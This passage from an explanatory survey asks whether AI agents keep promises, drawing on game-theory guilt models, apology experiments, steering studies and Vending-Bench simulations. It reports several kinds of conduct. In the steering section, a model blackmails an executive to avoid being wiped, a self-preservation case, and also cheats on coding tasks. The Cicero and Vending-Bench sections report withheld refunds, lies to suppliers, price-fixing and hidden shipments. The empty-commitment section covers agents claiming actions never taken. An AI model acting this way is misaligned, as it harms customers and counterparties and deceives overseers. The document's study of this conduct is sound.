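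This exceeds the certain 2 points from hare when *q* is above about 0.39. Three versions of this rule, each estimating *q* differently from the public record, matched the agents' choices about equally well. An agent that relies on the record this way will stop cooperating with honest partners if enough of their actions go wrong. That may take time, and most of these games lasted only one, two or four rounds.

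Agents could not lie in this game because their reports always matched their actions. The study is therefore evidence about the reliability of records rather than promises.

### Do the models believe that nobody will know?

In these studies, and even in a better-designed experiment, a model that is told its choice is anonymous may not act as though it were. Researchers still read the answer, and the model may have learned from its training data that they usually do. Abeler and colleagues found that people lied less when experimenters could see the true number, even though the experimenters couldn't link it to a person.

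A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues found that leading models could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance. A prisoner's dilemma with a payoff table and an anonymity notice should be particularly easy to recognise, since published descriptions of similar experiments are common.

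In the Hierarchical Game, Seyedin and colleagues told some agents that they were playing with people and others that they were playing with AI models. For five of the six models tested, cooperation stayed between 96% and 100% whatever the agents were told. The researchers conclude that beliefs about opponents made no difference. But the agents may not have believed that they were playing with people, in which case the experiment never changed their beliefs. Cooperation was also already so high that it had little room to rise.

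The same doubt applies to the 11.6-point difference that Jung and colleagues found. The figure understates how much the models' behavior would change without observation if they acted as if even their anonymous choices might be recorded, and overstates it if they inferred that the experiment was about reputation and behaved as it seemed to call for. A model might also cheat more freely in a test than in a real deal, because in a test no real customer goes without the meals it paid for.

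## Attempts to give artificial agents an internal motive

In the experiments described so far, researchers had to infer an agent's motive from its behavior. Some researchers have instead built a motive into artificial agents and observed the results, first in small learning programs and then in simulated populations. With language models, they have mostly looked for signs that the models already have something similar.

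### Guilt as part of the reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, making actions that earn more reward more likely. In 2020, Nguyen and colleagues lowered an agent's reward whenever it gave its partner less than the partner expected. Their agents were not language models. They learned simple games from scratch, mostly versions of the stag hunt. In one version, the payoffs were:

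| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent hunts stag | 40 each | Agent 0, partner 30 |
| Agent hunts hare | Agent 30, partner 0 | 20 each |

The penalty is θ times the partner's shortfall, as in simple guilt. To work out what the partner expects, the agent needs two beliefs: the chance *q* that the partner will hunt stag, and the chance *s* that the partner gives to the agent hunting stag. The partner's expected payoff is then

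E = 40qs + 30(1 − q)s + 20(1 − q)(1 − s).

If the partner hunts hare, the agent earns 20 by also hunting hare and 0 by hunting stag, but hunting hare lowers its partner's payoff from 30 to 20. The agent feels guilty only if it thinks the partner expected more than 20, which requires *q* and *s* to be above one-third if they are equal. If both are one-half, *E* is 22.5, and the agent prefers to hunt stag alone only if θ is above 8. In this version, Nguyen and colleagues set θ to 200, so an agent would give up 200 points to spare its partner an unexpected loss of one point. The caterer with ordinary guilt needed a θ of only 1.33.

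Agents that updated *s* as they played cooperated more after 500 steps than equally guilt-prone agents that never updated it. The difference was largest when both players started out unlikely to cooperate.

The researchers also put two agents on a four-by-four grid with a moving stag and some hares. Catching the stag together earned each agent 4 points. An agent that caught a hare alone earned 3 and left its partner with nothing, and if both caught hares, each earned 2. Self-interested agents didn't learn to cooperate, even when they started next to the stag. Agents with guilt and agents that disliked unequal payoffs both learned to cooperate. When the agents started next to the hares, those with guilt learned faster than those that disliked inequality, and those that also updated *s* learned fastest.

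The stag hunt is an easy test of a motive to keep agreements, because an agent loses by cheating a cooperative partner. If its partner hunts stag, the agent earns 40 by joining in and only 30 by hunting hare. Guilt helped these agents settle on the better of two stable outcomes. But they had made no promises, and they didn't face the caterer's temptation, which is to earn more by breaching even though the customer has kept its side.

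Like simple guilt in general, this penalty can in principle apply to an undetected breach. But the agents in these games learned after each game whether both players had cooperated, and they knew the payoff of every outcome. A caterer's agent would have to estimate how much worse off the customer is for getting ordinary vegetables.

The way these agents update their beliefs would cause more trouble. After each game, an agent moves *s* towards what it has just done, assuming its partner saw it. If *s* starts at 0.8 and the agent gives the new evidence a weight of one-half, *s* falls to 0.4 after one defection and 0.2 after two. A hidden breach doesn't change the customer's expectations, but an agent using this rule would still conclude that the customer had come to expect less, so its guilt would fade with each undetected breach.

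### When guilt spreads through a population

Even if designers can build guilt into an agent, they still need to know how it will do among agents without it. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023) studied this in *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, using simulated populations whose members play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and tend to copy whoever earns more. In each round, a player can pay a cost *c* to give its partner a larger benefit *b*.

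Guilt in this model is a count of wrongs and doesn't depend on expectations. *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* describes such a count, which rises by one when the agent does something wrong, such as breaking a prior commitment to cooperate. The agent gives up some of its payoff to lower the count by apologising or punishing itself. Cimpeanu and colleagues treat every defection as a wrong, and their agents make no commitments.

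An agent with *non-social guilt* feels guilty after its own wrongdoing, whatever its partner feels, while an agent with *social guilt* feels guilty only if its partner also feels guilty after doing wrong. Social guilt takes more effort because the agent has to find out what its partner feels. The most important guilt-prone agents defect in the first round, then cooperate from then on if they feel guilty about it.

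Suppose that cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 2, that relieving guilt costs 2, and that each check on a partner costs 0.1. Over ten rounds, the payoffs are:

| Type of guilt | Earns with its own kind | Earns with a defector that feels no guilt | Defector earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-social | 7 | −11 | 18 |
| Social | 6.9 | −1 | 0 |

The agent with non-social guilt takes a penalty for its first defection and then cooperates nine times with a partner that always defects. The defector earns a payoff of 18 against this agent, while two guilt-prone agents playing together earn 7 each, so others copy the defector. The agent with social guilt detects that its partner feels no guilt and keeps defecting, so it loses only the payoff deducted for checking.

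When any agent could meet any other, non-social guilt never became established. Social guilt spread if checking reduced an agent's payoff by a small enough amount, and was most common when guilt reduced the payoff by about as much as cooperating did. If guilt reduces the payoff by less than that, an agent does better to keep defecting and put up with the guilt. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, describes a similar 2017 result in which cooperation thrived only when guilt was mutual.

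Even social guilt was not stable. Once nearly every agent has it, an agent can do better by switching to non-social guilt, because it no longer has to check. Defectors then exploit the agents that have switched, and social guilt spreads again among the defectors.

The results changed when agents dealt only with their neighbours in a network. On a grid where each agent had four neighbours, social guilt was the most common strategy over a wide range of guilt costs when *b* was 2 and checking reduced an agent's payoff only slightly. Some agents with non-social guilt survived too. They did best in networks where a few agents had many connections and *b* was 4. Guilt-prone agents in these networks formed clusters and mostly dealt with one another, which protected them from defectors. A firm's agent that bargains with strangers on an open market would have less of this protection.

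### Guilt when the partner's conduct is hidden

Social guilt depends on knowing how the partner feels about its own wrongs, which is hard to find out when those wrongs are hidden. For example, a customer's agent that can't see what a caterer buys has to guess whether its partner is conscientious.

To see how much a wrong guess matters, suppose a defector passes for guilt-prone with probability *r* and, if it does, fools its partner for all ten rounds. With the numbers above, the agent with social guilt then earns −1 − 10.1r against a defector on average, and the defector earns 18r. In a large population split evenly between the two types, the guilt-prone agents do better if

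6.9 − 1 − 10.1r > 18r,

which means that *r* has to be below about 0.21. If defectors can pass for guilt-prone more often than that, social guilt loses its advantage for the same reason as non-social guilt. An agent could protect itself by assuming the worst of anyone it can't check, but it would then feel no guilt towards honest partners either.

In *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018) model agents that fake guilt. Players repeat a prisoner's dilemma for an average of 20 rounds in the main simulations. They do the opposite of what they intended 1% of the time. A guilt-prone player cooperates until its partner defects, apologises for its own accidental defections and forgives partners who apologise. A faker always defects and always apologises, and its apology succeeds with probability *p*. Everyone can see a defection but not whether it was an accident, so the breach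 is ambiguous.

Guilt-prone players did best when guilt was hard to fake and dealings lasted a long time. When guilt was easy to fake, it helped them if apologizing meant losing points. At a *p* of 0.95, the best of the penalties that Rosenstock and O'Connor tried was 0.4 points, compared with the 2 points that each player earns from a round of mutual cooperation. A faker loses the 0.4 points after nearly every round, while a guilt-prone player loses them after about one round in a hundred. At lower values of *p*, the best penalty was smaller, and when fakers were easy enough to spot, any penalty only hurt the guilt-prone players.

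This remedy doesn't work for an invisible breach, because nobody asks the caterer to apologise for vegetables that seem fine. The caterer loses nothing by keeping quiet, but if it feels guilty enough to confess, it gives up some of its payoff to apologise and may lose the customer. In these models, guilt benefits an agent because others see the apology, the return to cooperation, or the emotion itself.

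### Apologies from language models

Language models apologise readily, and some researchers have tested whether they behave better afterwards. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told two copies of the same model that they had just played a round of the prisoner's dilemma. In the standard version, each player received 2 penalty points if both had cooperated and 6 if both had defected. If only one had defected, that player received none and the other received 10. Each agent decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words and chose a reason from a list. Both agents then saw each other's decision, message and reason, and chose again whether to cooperate or defect.

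Nothing was hidden from either side. The prompts also described the game as repeated, so an agent that defected after apologising could expect its partner to respond, although the experiment ended after that choice.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologised almost every time they had defected, but rarely when only their partner had. Mistral Large 3 apologised even when its partner had cheated it. In the trials where agents knew only about the latest round, Mistral apologised in all 30 such cases, and both agents then defected every time.

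In a second experiment, an apologising agent could also take over some of its partner's penalty points. The table covers cases where the agent had defected against a cooperating partner. The first column of figures comes from the first experiment and the rest from the second.

| Model | Cooperated after apologising | Paid compensation | Cooperated after paying | Partner cooperated after payment |
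| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 29 of 30 | 29 of 29 | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 8 of 30 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 14 of 30 | 5 of 14 | 6 of 14 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 30 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

Claude cooperated more often after apologising than when it hadn't apologised (41%). But both Claude agents cooperated in only 3 of the 14 cases where one had paid compensation, compared with 9 of the 16 where one had only apologised. Mistral always paid, and its partner almost never forgave it. Gemini apologised without paying 22 times and cooperated afterwards each time, but its partner defected in 18 of those cases.

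These figures don't measure how often agents broke promises, because some apologies contained no promise and some agents confused the two options. After a round in which both players had cooperated, one Claude agent wrote "Let's try cooperating with mutual OptionA next round", but Option A was defection. In another case, Claude spent two points, recommended Option A and then chose it, so it did what it had said it would. Other cases look more like broken promises. In one, a Claude agent proposed that both choose the cooperative option and then defected against a partner that cooperated. Ufeoshi and colleagues give these as examples and don't count how often each kind occurred.

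The results for GPT-5.5 and Gemini resemble guilt most closely, since both models apologised mainly for their own defections and then made amends. But an agent that cared only about its own penalties could have done the same to restore profitable cooperation. The agents also hadn't chosen to defect. The researchers had only told them that they had. In a better test of guilt, researchers would tell the agent that its partner hadn't noticed the defection and couldn't find out. A strategic agent would then have no reason to confess or make amends.

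### Looking for guilt inside a model

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked for emotions in the internal activity of the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it write about 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words and recorded its internal activity as it processed the stories. For each emotion, they averaged this activity and subtracted the average across all emotions. The result is a vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that stands for that emotion.

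The researchers could then *steer* the model by adding or subtracting a vector while it worked, and see whether its choices changed. In one scenario, the model learns that an executive may be about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. The model blackmailed him in 72% of trials when steered slightly towards "desperate", and in none when steered by the same amount towards "calm".

Steering also affected how often the model cheated on programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly. The cheating rate rose from about 5% when the model was steered strongly away from "desperate" to about 70% when it was steered strongly towards it. In one example, the steered model cheated without any sign of desperation in its text, so a researcher who read only its explanations would have missed what had changed its behaviour.

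There is much less evidence about guilt. Sofroniew and colleagues found a "guilty" vector, which makes words such as "guilt", "conscience" and "shame" more likely. They also checked that the vector responds to guilt when nobody names it, using a message from someone who had forgotten their mother's birthday. This shows that the model can represent guilt, including a user's, but not that it feels anything similar about its own conduct or that guilt stops it from breaking promises. The effects of desperation and calm can't settle this, because those are different emotions and the tasks involved no promise to a counterparty.

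Another result was that pushing the model away from "nervous" made it blackmail more often and express fewer moral reservations. Some of what looks like conscience in a model may therefore depend on something closer to worry. An agent that keeps its promises because it is nervous about the consequences might stop keeping them once it felt safe.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) raises a more general objection. People often write about guilt, so a model that learns to predict human writing will represent the concept, and changing that representation will change what the model writes, even if the model has no guilt of its own. The paper argues that a representation would have to track the system's own history to be evidence that the emotion belongs to the agent. For a caterer's agent, researchers could check whether the guilt vector becomes more active after the agent has secretly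 swapped the vegetables than after it reads about another caterer doing so. They could then steer against guilt and see whether hidden breaches become more common. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting internal state that tracked the assistant character's emotions, although they note that the model can keep track of those emotions by looking back at earlier parts of a conversation.

### A motive or an expectation of being checked

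Trainers can penalise only the breaches they detect. An agent that has learned to keep its word can therefore have the same training record as one that has learned to keep it only when someone might check. Even the guilt penalty in the 2020 experiments has this problem, because a program that saw everything the agents did calculated the penalty and subtracted it from their reward.

The obvious test is to tell the agent that nobody will check, but it may not believe this. Researchers can get around the problem by changing the penalty as well as the chance of inspection, and measuring how large a gain it takes to make the agent breach. Suppose the agent believes it will be caught with probability *p*. If caught, it expects to lose a stated penalty *L* and some further cost *H* that nobody has mentioned, such as retraining. It also has an internal motive worth *k*. It breaches when the gain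 exceeds

p(L + H) + k.

Four measurements are enough to separate these (the figures are invented):

| Inspections | Gain needed when L is 50 | Gain needed when L is 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent | 24 | 34 |
| Rare | 17 | 22 |

With frequent inspections, raising the penalty by 50 raises the gain needed by 10, so the agent must believe that *p* is 0.2. With rare inspections, the same increase raises the gain needed by only 5, so the agent must believe that *p* is 0.1. With no stated penalty, the gain needed would be 14 under frequent inspections and 12 under rare ones. Lowering *p* from 0.2 to 0.1 therefore removes 2 points, so *H* is 20 and accounts for 4 of the 14 points. The remaining 10 points are *k*, which the researchers could estimate without convincing the agent that it was unobserved.

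The method assumes that the agent believes the stated penalties and that higher penalties don't make it expect more inspections. The *k* it measures could also include obedience, so the instructions should tell the agent neither to honour the contract nor to maximise profit. The method also doesn't separate guilt from a dislike of breaking one's word.

Researchers could check the method on agents whose training they control. They would train two copies of a model, penalizing one for every breach and the other only for breaches the customer could detect. If the method works, it should usually find a smaller *k* in the second copy. If it finds the same *k* in both, either the method has failed or the difference in training didn't change the motive. Tests on deals where the agent has good reason to believe nobody can check would help show which.

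## Long simulations and real use

The experiments on AI agents so far have mostly tested one deal or a short game. In longer simulations and in real trade, an agent can make many promises, and researchers check the record afterwards to see which ones it kept. Much of the early work used a board game.

### Programs that punish broken agreements

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a country on a map of Europe. Before each turn they negotiate in private, but nothing they say is binding, and then they all reveal their orders at once. A player sees an ally's betrayal as soon as the orders appear, and can retaliate if it still has enough armies and turns left. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) points out that plotting against a third player, by contrast, has to stay secret to succeed.

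In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022), Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind built Diplomacy agents that could make formal contracts for the coming turn. These agents were not language models. In one version, two agents could agree to stay out of each other's territory, and in the other they could agree on the exact moves each would make. When contracts were binding, agents that could make them won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't communicate.

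The researchers then made the contracts non-binding and added agents that broke them. The more sophisticated of these simulated the next turn, assuming its partner would keep the contract, and then chose the best move for itself. It won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts.

One defence was to ignore anyone who had broken a contract for the rest of the game. A stronger one was to make the offender lose. A *sanctioning agent* picks the move that maximises

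Vᵢ − αVⱼ,

where Vᵢ is its own chance of winning, Vⱼ is the offender's, and α, which the researchers set at 1, is the weight it gives to punishment. Suppose its best ordinary move leaves it with a 15% chance of winning and the offender with 20%, while an attack leaves them with 13% and 10%. The first move scores −5 and the attack scores 3, so the agent attacks, although this lowers its own chance of winning. When most players were sanctioning agents, habitual contract-breakers won less often than they did.

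Kramár and colleagues tuned a contract-breaker to do as well as possible against six sanctioning agents. It kept every contract until the immediate gain from a breach was large enough and the other players' ability to retaliate was low enough.

| | Contracts to keep the peace | Contracts on exact moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contracts honoured | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the breach | 82 | 93 |
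| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Share of games with a breach that it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Wins compared with a sanctioning agent | 1.7% more | 1.0% more |

The agent won 53% of games against six opponents, which is a high rate, but it breached when it was already in a strong position and might have won many of those games anyway. Across all games, a relative advantage of 1.7% raises the win rate by only about a quarter of a percentage point, if every game has one winner.

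This agent had no motive to keep its word, yet it kept almost every contract while retaliation was a threat. Its record would therefore mislead anyone trying to predict its behavior without that threat. Kramár and colleagues also found that the protection wasn't fully stable. Punishing others disadvantages the agents that do it, so agents that kept learning might stop punishing or start breaking contracts themselves.

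### Did Cicero keep its word?

In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, an AI system that played the full game of Diplomacy and negotiated with people in ordinary English. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive AI systems, quotes Meta's researchers as saying they had trained Cicero to be "largely honest and helpful" and that it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. But after examining transcripts of Cicero's games, the survey concludes that Cicero planned deceptions, broke deals it had agreed to and betrayed allies once they no longer helped it win.

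Part of the dispute is about the word "intentionally". If Cicero promised to support an ally while planning to do so, and then switched to a better move, it broke a promise without lying. Training a system to describe its current plans honestly doesn't stop it from changing them. The charge of premeditation is more serious because it means Cicero never planned to keep the promise. Contradictory messages to two players at the same time would be good evidence of premeditation, but a betrayal several turns later would not.

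The survey has stronger evidence on whether Cicero broke deals than on how often it did. Two of its main examples are selected messages from a single game. In another, a player asked Cicero where it had been and Cicero made up a story about a girlfriend, which was a lie about a fact and broke no promise.

Later work on language models in Diplomacy hasn't settled how often the models keep their agreements. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) observes that many studies focus more on who wins than on the negotiations. It uses a language model to label the tactics in players' messages and relates these to success in the game. One label covers plans, thoughts and goals about a move, so it can apply to a firm promise or to thinking aloud. To measure promise-keeping, researchers would have to separate the two and compare each promise with the orders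 that followed.

### A refund that never arrived

*Vending-Bench 2*, from the company Andon Labs, tests agents over a much longer period. An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, and its score is its bank balance at the end. It has to find suppliers, set prices and answer customers. According to Epoch AI's description of the test, also titled *Vending-Bench 2*, some suppliers are adversarial, some deliveries fail and customers ask for refunds.

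According to the website Claude World, the instructions told Claude Opus 4.6 to "do whatever it takes" to maximise its balance. When a customer named Bonnie emailed about an expired Snickers bar, the agent promised her a $3.50 refund but never sent it. Its reasoning included "Every dollar counts". TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* also reports that this model avoided refunds.

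A customer in Bonnie's position would eventually notice that no money had come, so the breach was visible. But someone owed $3.50 can do little to punish the breach.

Claude Opus 5 handled customers differently. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that the model never lied to them directly but deliberately ignored requests for refunds they were owed. It paid out just $8.54 in refunds across six runs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Ignoring a request breaks no promise, but it left customers no better off than a broken promise would have. Similarly, the other diners gained nothing when Claude's agents stopped announcing the cheap dish.

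### Price agreements between rival agents

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. They know their rivals are AI agents but not which models. They can also complain to the management, which accepted complaints but never acted on them, according to Inc. Russia.

In one game, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle, when a bottle cost $1.50 to buy. Once its rivals agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day Opus 5 also charged $2.14. Although GPT-5.6 Sol had broken the agreement first, it then asked the management to intervene, fine Opus 5 or disqualify it.

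Merely matching the lower price is a weak punishment for undercutting. Suppose three machines sell 90 bottles a day between them. At the agreed price of $2.15, each sells 30 and earns $19.50. An agent that undercuts the others by a cent and takes all the sales earns $57.60 that day, a gain of $38.10. If the others match its price the next day and nobody cuts further, each earns $19.20 a day, 30 cents less than under the agreement. Those losses would take 127 days to cancel out the gain, so the rivals would have to start a price war to deter the breach.

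TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces with rivals across all its runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In ContractSim, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol broke far more contracts than Opus 5 when both played the customer. The truce counts alone don't show that Opus 5 is the least reliable of the three, because an agent that makes more truces has more to break. Calculating a rate would require the number of truces each agent made.

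The same problem affects counts of how often agents collude. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents. Andon Labs found that this explained only part of the difference, since the share of emails that proposed coordination was still more than twice as high for Fable 5 as for Opus 4.8.

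Price-fixing agreements are also an awkward test of promise-keeping, because breaking one hurts the other sellers but helps their customers, and competition law forbids many such agreements. Opus 5 at one point recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against it, but TechRepublic says the model later moved towards similar coordination. An agent with a strong motive to keep legitimate promises might still refuse to join a price-fixing agreement, or withdraw from one. Withdrawing openly would differ from what GPT-5.6 Sol did, which was to get the other sellers to agree and then undercut them.

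### Breaches that the other side may never notice

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) described behaviour closer to an invisible breach. GPT-6 Sol sold stock that it had promised to pull. Whoever received the promise would probably never have known unless they checked the machine or heard from a buyer. GPT-6 Sol also kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for. Grok 4.7 went further and wrote in its own notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. In these two supplier cases, the agent profited from a supplier's mistake, which may not break any promise but does depend on the supplier not finding out.

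Opus 5.5 thought about colluding with its rivals roughly thirty times but decided against it each time. It still lied to suppliers about facts, including terms they had already agreed. In one run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00, a discount it had asked for and failed to get. The new supplier had no way to check the claim and matched the price.

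Andon Labs could identify the lies because it had the agents' emails, notes and reasoning. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see at the time, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made the figure up.

Broken promises need a similar rule. A run can involve 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to the news site TechFeed, and an agent may no longer be able to see a promise it made months earlier in the simulation. If it breaks that promise, it could have forgotten it. Opus 4.6's reasoning about Bonnie's refund makes forgetting unlikely in her case, but the summary of GPT-6 Sol's conduct doesn't show whether it could still see its promise when it sold the stock.

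The link between honesty and profit is also unclear. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance, $15,515, and Andon Labs says it never lied. Opus 5.5, which had given up collusion, averaged $9,235, while Opus 5 averaged $11,182. The gap between the two Opus models could be due to chance, because each model had only five or six runs and Opus 5's average is uncertain by plus or minus $2,094.

All of this happened in a simulation, and the models knew it. Inc. Russia reports that the researchers acknowledged this and regard the test as a source of individual observations more than a firm ranking of models. But Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, doesn't dismiss the results. He argues that people usually know the difference between a game and real life, but nobody has shown that current models do.

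### Real goods, delivered by people

AI agents have also bargained over real belongings. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell for them, each with a $100 budget. Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to trade. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. In the market whose deals were honored, where every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

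The employees then brought in their belongings and exchanged them in person. An agent that had agreed to sell a snowboard couldn't keep it or send a worse one, and the buyer's agent couldn't withhold payment. Project Deal therefore shows that agents can reach agreements that people are willing to carry out, but not whether the agents would have done so themselves. The people also had good reasons to deliver, since they were trading face to face with colleagues.

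Even so, an agent can commit its principal to something without asking. One agent offered another employee a free day with its principal's dog, and both people followed through. During the long discussion about it, an agent invented details about its life, including a move to a new home. If it had invented a promise in the same way, its principal would have had to either keep a promise she had never made or break her agent's word.

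A real trial in which an agent controls stock or payments could reveal a breach. Anthropic had earlier let Claude run a vending machine in its office. Radio Royal reports that Claude hallucinated so badly that it promised to meet customers in person. No program could have kept that promise, so the incident doesn't show whether an agent would break a commitment when tempted.

Project Deal also provides evidence that people can lose money without noticing. In two parallel markets, which led to no real exchanges, Anthropic randomly gave some employees Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model than Opus. Across the markets, an Opus seller got an average of $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Yet employees rated the fairness of individual deals almost the same on a scale from 1 to 7, with averages of 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku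 agents. Nobody had cheated them, but people who don't notice a worse price may not notice a breach of similar size.

### What incident records leave out

Reports from real use have a *selection problem* because they include only breaches that somebody notices or finds in a log. If agents make *N* deals and breach a share *b* of them, and people detect a share *d* of those breaches, the record contains *N* × *b* × *d* incidents. A small number of incidents could therefore mean that agents rarely breach deals or that most breaches go undetected.

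The record can even point in the wrong direction. Suppose agents breach more often when the customer can't see it (the figures are invented):

| | Customer can see a breach | Customer can't see a breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Breaches | 50 | 300 |
| Share of breaches detected | 90% | 2% |
| Incidents on record | 45 | 6 |

Agents are six times as likely to breach when the customer can't see it, although incident counts show more than seven times as many visible breaches as hidden ones.

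Logs help expose breaches only if someone searches them and has a reason to report what they find. When a caterer's agent buys ordinary vegetables instead of organic ones, the invoices show it, but the caterer profits from the breach and the customer, who would complain, never sees them. Andon Labs doesn't profit when its agents cheat simulated customers, and it can read everything the agents write, so its reports include breaches and lies that the other side couldn't have discovered. Its researchers still have to find these among thousands of messages. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that they found no instances of the deceptive behaviour they had seen in earlier models, but how much that shows depends on how thoroughly they looked.

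Random audits would avoid much of the problem. An auditor would choose deals without knowing whether anyone had complained, then compare each promise with invoices, payments and stock records, since the agent's own account might be false. If 1% of deals involved a breach that such records reveal, a random sample of 300 would contain none only about 5% of the time. Finding none in a sample of that size would therefore be fairly strong evidence that the rate is below 1%, whereas 300 deals without a complaint could include any number of breaches that nobody noticed.

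## How AI agents differ from people as promisers

None of the experiments above gave people and LLM agents the same test of promise-keeping. But researchers have compared the two in related games and measured how often AI agents promise things they cannot do.

### Promises an agent has no means to keep

A chatbot that replies "I'll remind you tomorrow" may not run again until the user next writes to it. *Empty Commitments* uses the term "empty commitments" for promises like this, which neither the agent's tools nor the software around it can carry out. The agent may lack a tool it needs, such as email, it may not be running at the promised time, or it may have no way to ask the colleague it says will call.

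The researchers gave 293 requests, such as a reminder to pay the rent, to four small models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. In one setup the models had no tools. A second setup added a few basic ones, and three others each added one way of making something happen later.

| What the model could use | Responses that failed | Feasible promises left without the necessary tool call |
| --- | --- | --- |
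| No tools | 45.9% | |
| Basic tools, such as a clock and a calculator | 32.8% | |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% | 7.6% |
| Basic tools and a memory that lasts between conversations | 28.8% | 8.6% |
| Basic tools and a way to pass requests to staff | 23.7% | 2.3% |

When models had no tools, 37.2% of responses contained an empty promise and another 8.7% reported an action that never happened, such as "Reminder set". With a scheduler, a model could also fail by promising a reminder and never scheduling it. The researchers call a promise *anchored* if, before finishing its reply, the agent makes a suitable tool call that leaves a scheduled task, a saved note or a ticket for staff. A caterer's agent could anchor a promise of 100 meals by entering the order in the kitchen's schedule. The researchers didn't check the details of each call, so a promise still counted as anchored if the reminder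 was set for the wrong day.

The 45.9% figure is probably too high for ordinary use. The researchers wrote about half of the requests themselves, and the models failed on only 26.2% of those adapted from voice-assistant commands. The automatic checker also flagged some replies that human reviewers considered honest. Allowing for these disagreements, the researchers estimate that the failure rate without tools is at least 31.5%.

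GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in only 4.4% of its responses without tools, mainly because it usually told users that it couldn't do what they asked. When it had a scheduler, it left 1.2% of its promises unanchored. These figures are less certain because the same model judged the responses, including its own.

### A breach without a decision to cheat

An AI agent can promise to send a reminder at nine the next morning even though it won't be running then. It has nothing to gain by breaking this promise. It also never decides whether to keep it, so guilt can't affect whether it sends the reminder, however high its guilt sensitivity θ. Guilt could stop the agent from making the promise, but only if the agent knew it couldn't keep it.

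Accurate information about its own abilities can help an AI agent avoid false promises. Telling the small models what they could and couldn't do between messages cut their failure rate from 45.9% to 25.0% when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. A firmer instruction, to call the right tool or admit that the task was impossible, cut failures by 40.6 percentage points without tools but by only 4.4 with a scheduler. It also made the models with a scheduler refuse more reminders that they could have set. Having the models rewrite faulty replies worked better, but it removed the false promises without scheduling the reminders.

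An agent can therefore intend to keep every promise and still have a poor record of doing so. If it sets no reminder for 7.6% of its promises and nothing else prompts it to act, it will break all of those. People forget promises too, but a person who promises to call on Thursday is still around on Thursday and may remember without a note. An agent may depend entirely on a written note and on something that starts it again. Even with both, an agent that reads "deliver 100 meals" in its schedule can still decide to cook 80.

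### People and models in the same games

In a trust game, one player sends points to another, who decides how much to return. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) compared people with three older chatbots, ChatGPT-4, Bard and Claude, in games where nobody had promised to return anything. When they played only once, people and chatbots all sent about half of their points, and the chatbots returned between 23% and 32%, compared with 17% for people. Expecting more rounds doubled what people returned in the first round to 34% and raised ChatGPT-4's return to 51%, but it did not raise the returns of Bard and Claude, which were 17% to 21%.

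Models can also earn as much as people in a negotiation while bargaining differently. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, then repeated each game with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each player privately valued most colours at between $0.10 and $1.00 a chip. GPT-4o's groups gained about as much from trading as people's did, while Gemini's gained less. People tended to offer about one chip for one, which they described as fair. The models often proposed trades that gained them little, sometimes offering as many as five chips for one, and the other players usually accepted.

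The experiment provides no evidence that an agent this accommodating is trustworthy. Each trade took effect as soon as the players agreed to it, so nobody had a chance to breach.

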